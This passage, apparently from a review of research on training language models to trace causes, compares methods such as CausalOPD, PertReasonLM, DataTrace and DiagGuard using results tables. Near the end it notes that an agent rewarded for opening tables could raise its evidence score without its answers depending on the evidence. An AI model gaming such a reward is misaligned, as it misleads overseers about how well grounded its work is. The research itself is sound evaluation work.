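| Imitating the teacher | 62.6 | 49.4 | 45.7 | 52.6 | 68.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.8 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| Teacher corrects whole attempts | 65.0 | 51.9 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Step rewards on whole attempts | 70.3 | 53.9 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 77.1 |
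| CausalOPD | 93.8 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no extra training | 74.7 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 71.4 | 87.3 |

In the main comparison, CausalOPD raised path correctness by 23.4 points over training in which the teacher corrects whole attempts without singling out the first mistake. The share of right conclusions with at least one confirmed wrong step was 4.4%, compared with 15.7% for that method. The fairest test of restarting from the first mistake is a comparison with the method that used the same rewards on whole attempts. CausalOPD raised path correctness by 18.7 points over that method, for which the share of right conclusions with a wrong step was 9.2%.

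Training with an outcome reward produced better conclusions than training by imitation, but worse steps between cause and effect. Scoring only the conclusions would have favored the method with the worse reasoning, which is a good argument for the third view.

An automatic scorer judged the paths against reference chains that weren't used in training. Three people who didn't know which method had produced each answer agreed with the scorer on about 91% to 92% of 150 sampled answers per field, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain a 23-point gain. The 4.4% figure is less certain because it is smaller than the rate at which the scorer and the raters disagreed. Experts made the industrial reference chains by correcting the teacher model's drafts. This might favour students of that teacher, although the students in the main comparison had the same teacher.

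Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to tracing an outcome back to its cause through known mechanisms, and explicitly exclude interventions and counterfactuals. A student might learn to find the stuck valve, but the tests don't include questions about how much cooler the air would be if someone had repaired it last week. On METER, models did worst on counterfactual questions like this.

### Knowing the rules and using them

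The untrained student model may have lacked knowledge of cooling systems or the law. Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving it the rules at test time, which raised its path score from 26.3% to 41.2%. After training, it scored 83.2% without the rules. The large teacher model scored 78.3% with the rules and 67.8% without them. A strong model can evidently make good use of rules supplied at test time, while the small one needed training.

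The rules also mattered during training. When the teacher marked the steps without them, the student's path score was only 60.7%, close to the score from correcting whole attempts. The method therefore depends on someone first writing correct rules, which is easier for air-handling units than for the causes of a recession.

Restarting from a random step gave only 41% of the benefit of restarting from the first wrong step. Reversing the order of training, so that it began with conclusions and ended with evidence, lowered performance by 16.4 points. Both results suggest that the improvement came from correcting chains of reasoning where they first went wrong, and not just from extra training.

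### Training on gene pathways

Kim and colleagues used their benchmark's reference paths to train PertReasonLM, a model based on Qwen3-4B. They trained it first on outcomes alone, then on written explanations of the reference paths and on predicting whether a link activates or inhibits. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward based on the outcome and 20% on matching the reference links.

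The table gives outcome scores when the prompt lists candidate routes. Guessing scores 0.333. The second column covers drugs in a cell type where the model had trained only on gene edits.

| Training | Average of ten test sets | Drugs in that cell type | Pairs of genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.341 | 0.372 |
| Outcomes only | 0.613 | 0.482 | 0.554 |
| Outcomes and steps | 0.681 | 0.608 | 0.535 |
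| With reinforcement learning | 0.704 | 0.609 | 0.537 |

Most of the improvement came from training on outcomes, but training on the steps added to it. The second stage also gave the model more training, which could have helped by itself, so Kim and colleagues gave other copies a similar amount of extra training on outcomes alone. The copy trained on steps did better on all eight test sets they compared. When both the gene edit and the cell type were new, that copy scored 0.743 and the others scored about 0.60.

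Training on the steps did not help with pairs of genes, where the score fell slightly. The model had trained on changes to single genes, so the pairs tested whether it could combine two mechanisms. This was a harsh test because the pairs also involved activating genes instead of silencing them, and the data came from another source. With only five pairs, the small drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model learned to combine mechanisms from training on the steps.

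Training improved the model's steps less than its answers. Without candidate routes in the prompt, the share of right answers that had a wrong reason fell from roughly 78% before training to 61% after the full training. Right answers with wrong reasons rose from 26.9% to 42.4% of all cases because the trained model got about twice as many answers right. Some of the reasons counted as wrong may be valid routes that the reference lacks.

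### Rewarding agents for opening the evidence

For DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to find faults in data pipelines. The model tried each task 12 times, and the reward for a right answer grew with the share of the reference path it had inspected. On about 500 runs kept out of training, the share of correct answers that had enough evidence behind them rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 29.2% to 36.7%, so the model investigated more thoroughly without getting fewer answers right.

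Training models to imitate good investigations made them less likely to support their correct answers with evidence. In one experiment, the share of correct answers that lacked support rose from 16% to 52%, and accuracy fell. In another, the share rose from 10% to 39%, although accuracy improved. Kwok and colleagues suggest that short, tidy examples teach a model to answer decisively, so it names the right table without checking how the fault got there.

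Rewarding the evidence may not have been essential either. On faults caused by renamed columns, a reward for correct answers alone cut the unsupported share from 62% to 29%, and adding a reward for evidence cut it to 21%. About four fifths of the improvement didn't need supervision of the steps, probably because agents that open the relevant tables are right more often, so rewarding correct answers also encourages opening them. This won't work where a model can get the answer just as reliably without the steps.

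### Checks without retraining

Lu and colleagues left the models unchanged and tried to prevent the errors they had found in failed diagnoses. Their prototype, DiagGuard, adds prompts and tools to an existing agent. Before its first query, the agent gets an overview of the data and a list of checks to make. It also has to reconcile its answer with the evidence it has gathered before committing to that answer.

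DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of framework, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from RCA100, where each combination was tested on only 57 failures, so the smallest gain amounts to two more correct diagnoses. The largest gain was for mABC with ByteDance's Doubao, a combination that started at 3.5% accuracy and so had plenty of room to improve. The median gain on RCA100 was 10.5 points. On a larger set of 400 incidents, ThinkDepth.ai gained 6.5 points with Qwen and 9.0 with Doubao.

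The agents' accounts of how faults spread also improved. Edge F1 rose in 11 of the 12 combinations on RCA100, with a median change of 0.10 across all 12. The share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. Confusion between the calling service and the one it called did not decrease (11.8% before and 13.6% after). The checks seem to have made agents gather more evidence without making them better at interpreting it.

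The agents also did more work with DiagGuard. On the 400 incidents, the Doubao agent processed 80% more text than it did without DiagGuard, and more searching might find more faults regardless of the prompts. But the extra work can't fully explain the gain, because with only the reasoning checks the agent processed even more text and gained just 4.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the full version.

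These results support the view that models have knowledge they don't always use, since DiagGuard left the models' parameters unchanged. But it also gave them advice on how to investigate, so some of the improvement may come from that advice.

### Learning to write like the reference

Training on steps can also teach a model the expected answer format. In CausalOPD, an answer with a missing stage or field fails, so some of the student's rise from 26.3% may come from learning to include every part. This has little effect on the 23.4-point gain over the comparison method, because that method trained the student on the same format.

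The risk is greater for PertReasonLM, because its reward includes matching the reference links. The expert audit left many of the reference paths in doubt, so the model may have learned to reproduce mistakes. In the blind review of biological support, its explanations scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model, so it learned more than how to match the references. But support for the individual links barely changed (0.74 against 0.73). The trained model mainly made fewer unsupported claims.

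The reward in DataTrace has a similar weakness, because an agent can open a table without using it. In the small masking pilot, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash, only two of 17 correct and supported diagnoses changed when the agent couldn't see the contents of the reference items it opened. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, but the result gives little reason to assume that opening those items determined its answers. Rewarding agents for opening more tables could therefore raise the evidence score without making their answers depend more on the evidence.

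### Whether the gains carry over

CausalOPD's industrial test included two cooling systems that the student had never seen, with different controls, sensors and faults. There the method beat imitation by 34.6 points, more than its average gain of 30.6 across the three fields. The student can't have memorised those systems, so it had learned something general about air-handling units. But because each field had its own student, the results don't show whether training on cooling faults would help a model with a diagnosis or a legal case.

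Kim and colleagues came closer to such a test by training some models only on drugs and others only on gene edits. On the kind of change they hadn't trained on, these models improved more than half as much as models trained on both. Models trained only on gene edits averaged 0.54 on drugs, compared with 0.68 after training on both and 0.37 with no training. The training did transfer, but all these models had learned outcomes as well as steps, so the improvement may not have come from learning the steps.

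The gains in DataTrace carried over unevenly. On renamed columns in two pipelines that the model hadn't trained on, the share of correct answers that were unsupported fell from 72% to 38% in one pipeline and from 77% to 61% in the other. Similar training hardly helped on the benchmark's standard tasks, which cover more kinds of fault. The 30-billion-parameter model got 5 of 128 runs right both before and after training. A stronger Qwen model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, and the unsupported share of its correct answers stayed at 13%.

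DiagGuard's rules came from failures in the railway booking system and still helped on two other applications. This is good evidence that the same mistakes recur in different software. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms in general, since all three applications are microservice systems in which faults spread in similar ways.
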